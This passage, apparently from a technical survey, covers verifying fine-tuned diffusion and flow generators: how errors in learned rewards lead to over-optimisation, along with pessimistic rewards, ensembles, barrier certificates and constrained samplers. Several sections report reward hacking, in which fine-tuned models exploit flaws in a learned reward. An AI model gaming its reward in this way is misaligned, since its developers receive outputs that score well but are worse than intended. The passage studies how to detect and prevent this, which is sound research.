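| 2 | 0.281 | 0.355 | 0.250 | 0.335 |
| 5 | 0.305 | 0.382 | 0.129 | 0.340 |
| 10 | 0.326 | 0.367 | 0.127 | 0.334 |
| 20 | 0.319 | 0.374 | 0.187 | 0.339 |

The lean version loses one cluster in every dimension, which accounts for its error of about a third. The full version is also far from optimal. The penalty weight is 0.3, so a gap of 0.319 corresponds to a path divergence of about 1.06 from the optimum, over fifty times the 0.02 considered earlier. The root-mean-square error of the control is 72% to 75% of the size of u*, and in 10 and 20 dimensions the two versions are about equally far off.

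Early stopping probably explains much of this. Each update moves the control's weights only 1% of the way towards the latest fit, so after all 120 updates the starting weights still make up 30% of the total. The full adjoint has the correct critical point in this problem, and the runs ended before reaching it.

The second problem steers a 16-dimensional representation of handwritten digits towards a single digit. For the digit 5, the control error was 37% with the full adjoint and 80% with the lean one. But the full version moved 5% of the way at each update, and the lean version only 0.7%. After 60 updates, the starting weights still made up 66% of the lean control, compared with 5% of the full one, so slower training could account for much of the difference.

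The lean version's difficulty also depends on the coordinates. Domingo-Enrich and Han note that in terms of log X, the noise no longer depends on the state, and the lean adjoint computed in that coordinate is identical to the full one.

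## When the reward is learned

The verification theorem takes the reward r as given. If a developer puts a learned reward r̂ in the terminal condition instead, the theorem certifies the control that is optimal for r̂. Even if training reached that control exactly and the certificate were perfect, the generator could still be suboptimal for the reward the developer intended.

A learned reward usually comes from comparisons in which people see two images for the same prompt and choose one. The developer then fits a network r̂ to these choices using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the predicted probability of choosing x over x′ is 1/(1 + exp(−(r̂(x) − r̂(x′)))). The comparisons determine r̂ only up to an added constant, which does not change the optimal control, but other errors in r̂ can change it.

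J is the objective with the intended reward r, and Ĵ is the same objective with r̂ in place of r. The optimal control is u* for J and û for Ĵ.

### When the error is small everywhere

Suppose |r̂(x) − r(x)| ≤ ε for every output x. The penalty is the same in both objectives, so J(u) and Ĵ(u) differ by at most ε for every control u. Hence

J(û) ≥ Ĵ(û) − ε ≥ Ĵ(u*) − ε ≥ J(u*) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because û is optimal for Ĵ. The optimum for the learned reward therefore loses at most 2ε on the intended objective. If a certificate shows only that a control is within g of the optimal value of Ĵ, the same steps give a loss of at most g + 2ε.

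The KL penalty gives a tighter bound on the loss when ε is small. The optimal path distribution for r̂ is the one for r, reweighted by exp((r̂ − r)/α) and normalised. The exponent varies by at most 2ε/α, so by Hoeffding's lemma the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most ε²/(2α²). By the gap identity, the loss is then at most ε²/(2α). For α = 1 and ε = 0.1 this is 0.005, compared with 0.2 from the first bound. The first bound is tighter when ε exceeds 4α.

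Both bounds require ε to hold for every image the generator could produce, and nobody can check that for a neural network trained on human choices. Developers can instead measure the average error on held-out data.

### When the error is small on average

Let the intended reward be 0 for every output. The learned reward is also 0, except on a region with base probability 10⁻⁶, where it is 20. The mean squared error under the base model is 10⁻⁶ · 20² = 0.0004. With α = 1, the tilted distribution gives the region a weight of 10⁻⁶ · e²⁰ ≈ 485, compared with about 1 for all other outputs. About 99.8% of the fine-tuned outputs then come from the region.

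The control that does this is optimal for r̂, with Ĵ = log 486 ≈ 6.2, and the verification theorem would correctly certify it. On the intended objective, it scores −13.8, while the base model scores 0. A validation set of 10,000 base outputs would have a 99% chance of missing the region and showing no error.

If the learned reward mistakenly gives a bonus to a region with base probability p, the fine-tuned model puts most of its probability there once the bonus exceeds about α log(1/p). For p = 10⁻⁶, this threshold is 13.8α, so at α = 0.1 a bonus of 1.4 is enough.

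A more careful version of the 2ε argument shows where accuracy matters. If u is within g of the best Ĵ, then

J(u*) − J(u) ≤ g + E_{u*}[r − r̂] + E_u[r̂ − r].

Only two averages matter. The first is how much r̂ underestimates the reward for outputs of the intended optimum, and the second is how much it overestimates the reward for outputs of the control being verified. In the example, the second average is 19.96.

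A learned reward that is accurate on base outputs stays accurate on fine-tuned outputs if fine-tuning changes probabilities only moderately. If no output becomes more than C times as likely, the root-mean-square error grows by a factor of at most √C. When learned rewards span a range R, C is at most exp(R/α) for the exact optimum. With R = α, the error grows by at most 65%. In the example, C is about a million, and the error grows from 0.02 to 20.

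A small enough average error would also rule out large errors on individual outputs. If every output has base probability at least p_min, no single error can exceed the root-mean-square error divided by √p_min. For texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, p_min is at most about 10⁻⁹⁴. Guaranteeing a maximum error of 1 this way would require a mean squared error below 10⁻⁹⁴.

### Correlated rewards

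*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires only that the learned reward correlate with the intended one on the base model's behaviour, which is a weaker and more realistic condition than a small error. One of its examples is a traffic simulator in which some cars are autonomous. Average speed correlates with short commutes when people drive normally, but autonomous cars trained to maximise average speed block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars behind them never arrive. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two points in which KL-penalised fine-tuning lowers the true acceptance rate, although the reward looked predictive in training.

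Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the intended reward. Let ρ be the correlation on base outputs, and measure each reward's gain over the base model in units of its own standard deviation there. Then

intended gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( learned gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²) ).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the fine-tuned outputs from the base outputs. It equals the squared ratio of fine-tuned to base probability, averaged over the base model's outputs, minus 1. The proof splits the standardised learned reward into ρ times the standardised intended reward and an uncorrelated remainder with variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, fine-tuning can raise the average of the remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²).

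If the learned scores of base outputs are Gaussian and training finds the tilted distribution, a learned gain of a standard deviations has χ² = exp(a²) − 1. With ρ = 0.9, the bound never guarantees an improvement of more than about half a standard deviation of the intended reward. It guarantees some improvement up to a ≈ 1.65, but beyond that the fine-tuned model could be worse than the base. The guarantee also depends on knowing ρ, and the spike in the earlier example would barely change ρ.

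### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty can protect against errors in a learned reward depends on the tail of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^{−tx} with t > 0. Power laws are the standard example.

If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a fine-tuned model can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. One can construct such a model by raising the total probability of outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) log(1/p), where p is the total probability of those outputs under the base model, and with a heavy tail it goes to zero as t grows.

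Suppose the reward error exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for x ≥ 1. Raising the probability of errors above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ adds 15 to the average learned reward but produces a divergence of only 0.0003. The other 99.999% of outputs are the same as before, so the intended reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

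A heavy upper tail in the learned reward r̂ makes the value function V = α log E_base[exp(r̂/α)] infinite for every α. There is then no tilted distribution or optimal control, so there is nothing to certify. The earlier quadratic reward also had an infinite value function, but a large enough α made it finite.

Pixel values lie in a bounded range, so a continuous reward network has a maximum and V is finite. The optimal model can still be bad. For example, if we clip the power-law error at 1,000 and set α = 1, V is about 979, and nearly all of the optimal model's outputs have an error of 1,000, which the base model reaches once in a billion samples.

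Light tails help if the error is also independent of the intended reward. Write r̂ = r + e. The weight exp(r̂/α) then factors into exp(r/α) and exp(e/α), so tilting by the learned reward changes the distribution of r exactly as tilting by r itself would. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the average intended reward grows without limit as the penalty weight goes to zero, provided the intended reward is unbounded. (The tails must be lighter than any exponential, or there is no optimum for small α.)

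Independence is the fragile assumption, as they acknowledge. To adapt one of their examples, suppose r follows N(0, 1) and the error has variance 4 when r is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of r. At α = 0.5, tilting by the exact reward raises the average r to 2, but tilting by the learned reward raises it only to 0.49. As α goes to zero, the average grows without limit under the exact reward but approaches 1 under the learned reward, because the largest errors occur among mediocre outputs.

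Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models for language, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences looked approximately normal. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model also looked approximately normal, though its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.4 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

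This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models. It does not cover image rewards, and 16,000 samples provide little information about events rarer than one in 16,000. Light tails also do not rule out the spike example, in which the error never exceeds 20.

### Over-optimised image generators

Experiments on diffusion and flow models show the pattern the theory predicts. *GARDO* trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval, a rule-based test of whether the right objects appear in the right number, colours and positions. The training did not use HPSv3, a learned model of human preference.

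| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO's method | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Without a KL penalty, the test score rose by half while the preference score fell well below the base model's. Diversity fell by about a quarter, compared with a third in the adjoint-matching experiment. The penalty prevented both declines, but the test score was lower after the same number of steps.

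Learned rewards fail in a similar way. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes training the flow model FLUX.1-dev on the preference score HPSv2. The score kept rising, but image quality collapsed around step 160, with heavy over-saturation. The paper attributes this partly to the training method. Group-based methods such as Flow-GRPO divide each score difference by the spread of scores within the group. This magnifies tiny differences when all the images for a prompt score almost the same, much as if α had become far smaller for that prompt. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) shows other late failures at step 780, where people appear in the images unprompted and the style drifts towards animation. KL penalties and tighter limits on each update delayed these failures.

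It is less clear whether a KL penalty does more than delay these failures. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that runs with and without the penalty show similar hacking once they reach comparable rewards. If so, the penalised run in the table may look better mainly because its reward had not risen as far. But Zhang and Liu compared two models with nearly equal success rates, and only the unpenalised one lost its varied backgrounds. Theory also favours the penalty, since a tilted distribution is the closest to the base model in KL divergence among all output distributions with the same average reward. Liang and colleagues give no numbers for their comparison, so the claim that the penalty only delays hacking is probably too strong.

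### Pessimistic rewards

A developer who knows where the learned reward is unreliable can subtract an error bound from it. In *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) assume a function ĝ such that, with high probability, the learned reward r̂ and the true reward r satisfy |r̂(x) − r(x)| ≤ ĝ(x) for every valid output x. They then fine-tune on r̂ − ĝ with the usual KL penalty.

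The pessimistic reward never exceeds the intended one, so the objective that a control achieves with r̂ − ĝ is a lower bound on what it achieves with r. And if û is optimal for r̂ − ĝ, then for any other control u

J(û) ≥ J(u) − 2E_u[ĝ].

This improves on the 2ε bound because the error bar matters only on the outputs of the rival u, so large errors elsewhere do no harm. In the spike example, with ĝ = 20 on the region and 0 elsewhere, the pessimistic reward is 0 everywhere, so the optimum is the base model.

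Uehara and colleagues bound the last term using the labelled data. If no output is more than C times as likely under the rival as under the distribution the labels came from, the loss is at most 2√C times the root-mean-square error bar on that data. With C = 100 and an error bar of 0.02, the bound is 0.4. The theorem therefore guarantees that the fine-tuned model does about as well as any model whose outputs the data cover, but not that it matches better models whose outputs fall outside the data.

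The guarantee depends on having a valid error bar for the learned reward. Uehara and colleagues can construct one when the intended reward belongs to the class of functions being fitted, for instance with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. For neural networks, they refit the reward on resampled data and take the lowest prediction, which is a sensible estimate but not a proven bound.

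In their experiments on DNA, RNA and images, the pessimistic versions beat ordinary fine-tuning on a separate test reward. The image experiment also shows that such a test is hard to set up. The aesthetic score they planned to use as the true reward was high for nearly identical images regardless of the prompt, so they had to add a vision-language model that set the reward to zero when the requested object was missing.

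*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses another form of pessimism. It replaces the reward of an image with the lowest reward within a small distance δ of it, because sharp peaks in a reward are suspicious. Sharpness correlated negatively with human preference, at −0.80 for the reward model PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. If the intended reward changes by at most Lδ over that distance, and at least one nearby image has an error below ε, then the flattened reward overrates the original image by at most ε + Lδ. Flattening removes narrow spikes, but it would not remove a broad preference for saturated colours, because all the neighbouring images are saturated too.

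### Ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested using several reward models at once for language models. One can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Averaging is the weakest choice because a large enough error in one model still raises the mean. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found significant over-optimisation of the mean on a summarisation task, and none after adding a penalty for disagreement.

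*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that the lowest score in an ensemble does not overestimate the true reward if at least one member does not. If this condition holds at every output, the minimum is a pessimistic reward and gives a valid lower bound on J.

Reward models often miss the same flaws. Hong and colleagues tested eight existing models on their pairs of clean and damaged images. Counting ties as half, the best model scored the clean image higher 68% of the time, and two did so only about 40% of the time, worse than chance. Agreement among such models would be weak evidence that an image is free of damage. Liang and colleagues found that adding a preference reward to GenEval restored backgrounds and made compositions more natural, but shortcuts could still dominate after enough training, so they recommend stopping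 early.

GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. This method worked well in the table above, but it would not penalise an error that all three models share.

### Fresh labels

People can also judge the fine-tuned model's own outputs. This measures E_u[r̂ − r], the overrating term in the earlier inequality. In the spike example, a few labels would reveal the problem, since nearly every output comes from the bad region.

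If people can score outputs between 0 and 1, the average intended reward is at least the average of 10,000 independent scores minus 0.012, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't depend on how accurate r̂ is. Subtracting the control penalty gives a lower bound on J, which is probably the most dependable statement a developer can make about a learned reward.

Fresh labels do not show that the model is near the intended optimum u*. Showing this would also require a bound on E_{u*}[r − r̂], and nobody can sample from u*. If the learned reward r̂ is too low for some kind of excellent image, fine-tuning will make such images rarer, and the labellers may never see one.

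The labels can also improve the reward for another round of training. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to tune the instructions of a vision-language model that checks for visual defects. The tuned model picked the clean image in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to the preference reward raised the realism score on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. A new round can uncover another error in the reward. Suppose two equally rare regions have mistaken bonuses of 25 and 30. At α = 1, over 99% of the bad outputs come from the second region, so labellers will usually discover the first error only after correcting the second.

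*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for algorithms that collect feedback as they learn. Its bounds separate the error from limited data, which more labels reduce, from the error that remains however many labels are collected because the class of reward functions does not contain the true one. The analysis assumes a pointwise limit on this second error and leaves heavy-tailed errors to future work.

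### Stronger penalties

A larger α always reduces the reward's influence on the optimal model. In the spike example, doubling α to 2 cuts the region's share of outputs from 99.8% to 2.2%, but it also halves the weight on every correct part of the reward.

Suppose the learned reward's error has mean zero and Gaussian-like tails of scale s on the base model's outputs. If the fine-tuned model has a KL divergence of K from the base model, the learned reward overrates its outputs by at most s√(2K) on average. The developer can estimate K by simulation, but a validation set cannot establish s, because s depends on the tail of the error.

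Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large a divergence the preference data can support. In their model, each possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation s, and a share p of the responses suits any given prompt. After M comparisons, chosen in advance, the gain in intended reward is at most

s · √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

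Raising K beyond the logarithm therefore cannot raise this limit, and may lead to over-optimisation. With p = 1, the logarithm is 13.3 for 300,000 comparisons. More data raises the limit slowly. Doubling the limit set by 1,000 comparisons would take about 8 × 10¹² comparisons, also with p = 1. The independence assumption is strong, since a real reward model learns about one response from similar ones. The square-root-logarithm law nevertheless fitted the experiments well, with R² between 97% and 99%. The experiments used language models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as learned rewards and a 70-billion-parameter model as the intended one, so the law has not yet been tested with human judges or image generators.

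Another option is to change the divergence. In the power-law example, the harmful model has a KL divergence of only 0.0003 but a χ² divergence of about 10⁸, so a χ² penalty would rule it out. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves finite reward guarantees for Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²), under a class of heavy tails where KL fails. In the language-model experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, unpenalised training lowered the intended reward from 16.4 to 9.2. Training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.8, and training with the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.9, a difference smaller than the spread between the KL runs.

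Switching to a χ² penalty on paths makes verification harder, because the penalty is not an average of ∫|u|² dt and the Cole–Hopf formula for V no longer applies. Tang warns that with a general divergence, the optimal controlled process may not produce the output distribution that is optimal when the same penalty is applied to outputs.

Some methods weaken the penalty without changing its formula. *GARDO* periodically replaces the base model in the KL term with the current fine-tuned model so that training can keep making progress. If each stage applied the penalty to every image and reached its exact optimum, k stages with weight α would end at the tilted distribution for weight α/k. A certificate for the last stage would bound the distance from the previous stage's model, not from the original base model.

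## Certificates for forbidden outputs

A generator can be exactly optimal for a correct reward and still produce forbidden outputs. Suppose a forbidden kind of output has probability 0.001 under the base model and a reward 5 below that of every other output. With α = 1, tilting multiplies its odds by e⁻⁵, which leaves a probability of about 6.7 in a million. A service that generates 100 million outputs would then release about 670 forbidden ones.

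With any finite reward, forbidden outputs that the base model can produce keep some probability in the tilted distribution. Reducing that probability to one in a billion would take a reward 13.8α below that of other outputs. A reward of minus infinity removes the forbidden outputs, and the optimal generator is then the base model conditioned on avoiding them. Under the original reward, that generator's objective is only 0.0000067 below the optimum, which is probably too small a difference for an optimality certificate to detect.

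A barrier certificate avoids this difficulty by bounding the probability of a forbidden output for whatever control the developer has.

### Barrier certificates

Let F be the set of forbidden outputs and u the trained control. A barrier certificate is a function ψ(t, x), smooth for t < T and continuous up to T, with these properties:

- ψ(t, x) ≥ 0 everywhere.
- ψ(T, x) ≥ 1 for every x in F.
- ∂ₜψ + (b + σu)·∇ψ + (σ²/2)Δψ ≤ 0 for every x and every t < T.

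The left side of the last condition is the average rate at which ψ changes along the sampler. The condition therefore makes ψ(t, X_t) a supermartingale, a process whose expected future value, given the present, never exceeds its current value.

These conditions imply that P(X_T in F) ≤ ψ(0, x₀). As in the verification proof, applying Itô's formula up to τₙ shows that the mean of ψ at the earlier of τₙ and any time before T is at most ψ(0, x₀). Since ψ is never negative, Fatou's lemma then gives E[ψ(T, X_T)] ≤ ψ(0, x₀) without a growth condition. ψ(T, X_T) is at least 1 when the output is forbidden and at least 0 otherwise, so its mean is at least P(X_T in F). With random starting noise, the bound is the mean of ψ(0, X_0).

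Take the Brownian sampler with its optimal push u = 1, and forbid outputs above 5. The function

ψ(t, x) = exp(4(x − t) − 8t − 8)

is positive, and at t = 1 it equals exp(4x − 20), which is at least 1 from x = 5 upwards. Its time derivative is −12ψ, the push contributes 4ψ and the noise 8ψ, so the third condition holds with equality. The probability of a forbidden output is therefore at most ψ(0, 0) = e⁻⁸, or about 0.00034. The output follows N(1, 1), so the true probability is about 0.00003. Changing the slope from 4 would only loosen the bound.

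This ψ increases with x, so a weaker push makes the third condition easier to meet. The same bound therefore covers any control that never exceeds 1, even if an engineer knows nothing else about it. Applying Girsanov's theorem and Pinsker's inequality with |u| ≤ 1 would give a bound of 0.5 on the rise in probability.

If ψ is at least 1 on F at every time, then ψ(0, x₀) bounds the probability that the sampler ever enters F. The proof stops the sampler when it first enters F. This bound is Ville's inequality, which *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) also uses. In the Brownian example, the chance that the path ever exceeds 5 is therefore at most 0.00034, and the actual chance is about 0.00005. Users see only the output, so a half-finished image can usually pass through F without harm.

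For a given control, the tightest possible ψ is the exact probability of ending in F from each time and state. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) describes barrier certificates as a substitute that takes less computation than finding this probability by dynamic programming but gives a looser bound.

*Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) allows ψ to rise by up to c per step on average, so the bound for a sampler with N discrete steps becomes ψ(0, x₀) + cN. This makes certificates easier to find, but certifying a bound of one in a million over 40 steps still requires c to be below 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

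### Learned supermartingales

Unlike the verification theorem, a barrier certificate requires only inequalities and does not require the control to be optimal. But someone still has to find ψ and prove that the inequalities hold at every state. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, train a neural network to obtain ψ. If the network's value is at most a at every permitted start and at least a′ on the unsafe set, the system avoids that set with probability at least 1 − a/a′. Dividing the network's value by a′ gives ψ.

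A second program then checks the result. It divides a bounded region into cells and uses interval-bound propagation to compute guaranteed limits on the network and its derivatives over each cell. If the limits satisfy the inequalities in every cell, the certificate is a proof. One of the systems is a randomly disturbed inverted pendulum, whose state is its angle and angular velocity.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) enforces the conditions during training rather than only checking them afterwards. It finds certificates for geometric Brownian motion in three to five dimensions, where the method of Neustroev and colleagues finds none. This is progress, but five dimensions is still far fewer than the 196,608 coordinates of a 256 × 256 colour image.

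*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning can produce the certificate as a by-product for policies that meet their specification with probability one. In the simplest case, the system earns a reward of 1 for each step inside a goal set, and future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. If the policy reaches the goal within H steps on average from every state, its value function rises by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step, on average, until the goal is reached. Subtracting the value function from its maximum, 1/(1 − γ), therefore gives a non-negative supermartingale.

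With γ = 0.99 and H = 100, the guaranteed rise is only 0.0037, while the value function can be as large as 100, so errors of 0.002 in a learned value function could make the check fail. The theorems cover continuous state spaces, but Abate and colleagues ran their experiments in finite grid worlds, where they could solve for the value function exactly.

Fine-tuning has a similar result. Let ψ_base be a barrier certificate for the base model, and let r_F be the highest reward of any forbidden output. Then

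ψ = ψ_base · exp((r_F − V)/α)

is a barrier certificate for the optimal control. In the opening example it gives 0.001 · e⁻⁵, which is the right answer. It shows that the optimum inherits a safety bound from the base model, improved if forbidden outputs have rewards below V and weakened if they have rewards above it. Unfortunately, this holds only for the exact V and the exact optimal control.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

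A related method identifies the states from which a system can still avoid a forbidden set. Let s(x) be a safety margin that is positive at allowed states and zero or negative at forbidden ones. For a system dx/dt = f(x, u) without noise, each control produces a path from state x at time t, and each path has a smallest margin. Define V(t, x) as the largest of these smallest margins over all controls. If V(t, x) ≤ 0, no control can keep the system out of the forbidden set. The states where this holds form the backward reachable tube.

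Suppose a point on a line drifts left at speed 2, a controller can push it at speed at most 1, and it must stay above 0 for one unit of time. Even if the controller pushes right as hard as it can, the point moves left at speed 1. So V(0, x) = x − 1, and no control can keep the point above 0 for the full time if it starts at or below 1.

This V satisfies a variant of the HJB equation,

min{ ∂ₜV + max over u of ∇V·f(x, u), s(x) − V } = 0, with V(T, x) = s(x).

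The second term is there because V can never exceed the current margin. The safest control pushes in the direction that raises V fastest.

Reachability analysis can also allow for disturbances, but it assumes they are bounded and takes the worst case. Gaussian noise has no bound, so a worst-case analysis of a noisy generator would conclude that noise could force a forbidden output from any state. The method therefore suits flow models that run without noise.

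In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) say that solving the equation on a grid is practical only up to about five dimensions. Above that, they use DeepReach, which trains a neural network on the equation itself, and test the result by simulation.

Their test takes the states where the learned value exceeds some level as a candidate safe set. It draws N states from this set, simulates the learned controller from each one, and counts the number k that end up in the forbidden set. Choose ε and β so that

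Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. Then, with confidence at least 1 − β, the unsafe fraction of the candidate set is at most ε.

Lin and Bansal first derive this inequality using scenario optimisation, which imposes a constraint on randomly sampled cases instead of every possible case, and may discard a few of the samples. They derive it again using conformal prediction, which calibrates a model's error rate on held-out data, and prove that the usual form of conformal prediction is a special case of the scenario method. If the candidate set is fixed in advance, the formula is just the standard confidence bound for a binomial proportion.

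The main example has three vehicles that must not collide, with nine state variables. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 simulated starts were unsafe, so the unsafe fraction is below 0.021% with 90% confidence. The other tests set β to 10⁻¹⁶, for a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, which is practical with such large samples. At that confidence, an older method that tolerates no failures could certify only a set with a relative volume of 0.56 as 99.999% safe. Accepting 99.974% safety raised the volume to 0.81.

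They then retrained the network on the simulated outcomes and looked for the largest set that is 99.99% safe. The set's volume rose only slightly, from 0.782 to 0.8 for the vehicles and from 0.334 to 0.366 for a six-dimensional rocket landing. When they added no-go zones to the landing problem, the original network had no certifiable set, while the retrained one had a set with a volume of 0.19.

Trying many candidate sets on the same samples and keeping the best one weakens the guarantee. With β = 10⁻¹⁶ this hardly matters, since a thousand attempts leave a total failure probability of at most 10⁻¹³.

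The sampling distribution matters far more, because the theorem bounds the unsafe fraction only for starts drawn as they were in the test. The unsafe starts may all be of one kind, such as nearly head-on approaches. If real traffic produces some starts up to 1,000 times as often as the test did, the real unsafe rate could be as high as 10% when the certified rate is 0.01%.

A generator with a fixed prompt avoids this problem, because the developer knows the exact distribution of the starting noise and can sample from it. The problem returns when users write the prompts, since nobody knows what they will type.

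### Why noise rules out certainty

Ideally, a certificate would guarantee that forbidden outputs never occur. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) seemed to offer such a guarantee for systems with noise. According to its Theorem 3, if the margin s decreases at an average rate of at most s whenever it is positive, the system stays in the allowed set forever with probability one.

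Clark and Fan (2023), in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, refute the claimed safety guarantee using Brownian motion and s(x) = x. Clark also wrote the original paper. The average rate of change is 0, which meets the condition, but a path that starts at 1 has a 32% chance of falling below 0 within one unit of time. The faulty proof works through the intervals between successive crossings of a level. When Brownian motion reaches a level, it immediately crosses that level infinitely often, so the proof doesn't cover any time after that moment.

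A corrected condition, also from So and colleagues, requires the push away from the boundary to grow at least in proportion to 1/s near it. If the push grows without limit but only in proportion to 1/√s, some paths still get through.

If a network's outputs are bounded and the last step adds Gaussian noise, the generator gives every region of positive volume some probability, however small. A developer who wants a forbidden region to have exactly zero probability has to remove that noise or let the control depend on it after it is drawn. The second option is possible because the noise comes from the computer's own random number generator.

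### Samplers with built-in constraints

Roboticists use diffusion models to plan movements, generating lists of waypoints instead of pixels. Several methods build safety conditions into the sampling with control barrier functions, which are margins s for which some control can always keep the system in the allowed set once it is there. *AegisFlow* (2026) calls a set with this property forward invariant and lets the set change over time. Without noise, it is enough to require ds/dt ≥ −κs for some gain κ > 0, which lets the margin shrink only slowly as it approaches zero.

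*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies this condition at every denoising step. It replaces the model's step with the closest one that satisfies the condition for each waypoint, found by solving a small optimisation problem. But sampling starts from noise, which usually violates the constraint. With a linear condition like the one above, the violation may shrink only like e^(−κt), so it would never reach zero in finite time. Two of the paper's three theorems guarantee safety only with "almost probability 1".

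In Xiao and colleagues' tests on mazes and simulated walking robots, some of the worst margins were negative, by less than a millionth. They suggest rounding errors or the gaps between sampling steps as the cause, but the exponential decay would have the same effect. Without the constraint, the planner violated it by as much as 0.98 in the maze. Adding the constraint raised the time per denoising step in the maze from 0.007 to about 0.106 seconds.

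A robot may be unable to follow a path even if every waypoint on it satisfies the safety constraint. *SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025) ran each method 100 times in a maze with two circular obstacles and counted a path as trapped if two consecutive waypoints were too far apart. This happens when some waypoints get stuck against an obstacle while the others move on.

| Method | Worst margin | Trapped paths | Score |
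|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion planner, no constraint | −0.83 | 0% | 1.57 |
| SafeDiffuser, basic | 0.010 | 100% | 1.44 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 0.010 | 72% | 1.44 |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | −0.003 | 69% | 1.51 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0.010 | 0% | 1.63 |

SafeFlowMatcher first generates a complete path with no constraint and then corrects it, so the waypoints start close to where they belong. It also replaces κs with a term proportional to |s − δ|^ρ, where δ is a small safety margin and ρ is less than 1. This brings a waypoint from a margin of s₀ up to δ within time (δ − s₀)^(1−ρ)/(κ(1 − ρ)). For a gap of 0.25 and ρ = ½, this bound is 1/κ, so the gain κ must be at least 1 to guarantee that the correction finishes within one unit of time. The proof applies to the continuous flow, but the figures in the table come from a loop with 256 correction steps, so they are test results.

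*D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) combines barrier conditions with a planner that refines the path at each denoising step. The paper reports better safety and success rates than earlier methods in four simulated robot-arm settings, and also tests the method on a physical arm.

*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) has the strongest theorem and the largest outputs. Its method adds a slack e(t) to the margin s. The slack starts large enough for the initial noise to count as allowed and falls to zero at the end. At each step, the sampler draws its noise and then chooses the smallest push that keeps the relaxed margin s + e at or above 1 − κΔt times its value before the step, where Δt is the step size and κΔt ≤ 1. By induction, the relaxed margin never becomes negative. Since the slack ends at zero, the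 output is allowed for every possible sequence of noise.

However, the algorithm enforces only a linear approximation of this condition, and Gadginmath and colleagues say they have no general bound on the accumulated error. Each of their image constraints requires a pixel to be within a certain distance of a target colour. For these constraints, the approximation errs on the unsafe side because it overstates the margin after a step. The exact condition would be easy to enforce here, since with κΔt = 1 it requires only that the pixel stay inside a shrinking ball around the target colour, and there is a simple formula for the nearest point of a ball.

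The paper tests the method on a pretrained model that generates 256 × 256 bedroom pictures, forcing a window of 50 × 70 pixels to match a given photograph. It reports no violations in any experiment. Each way of shrinking the slack was tested on 500 pictures, and 500 samples without a violation show only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Variety in the rest of the picture fell by about a tenth.

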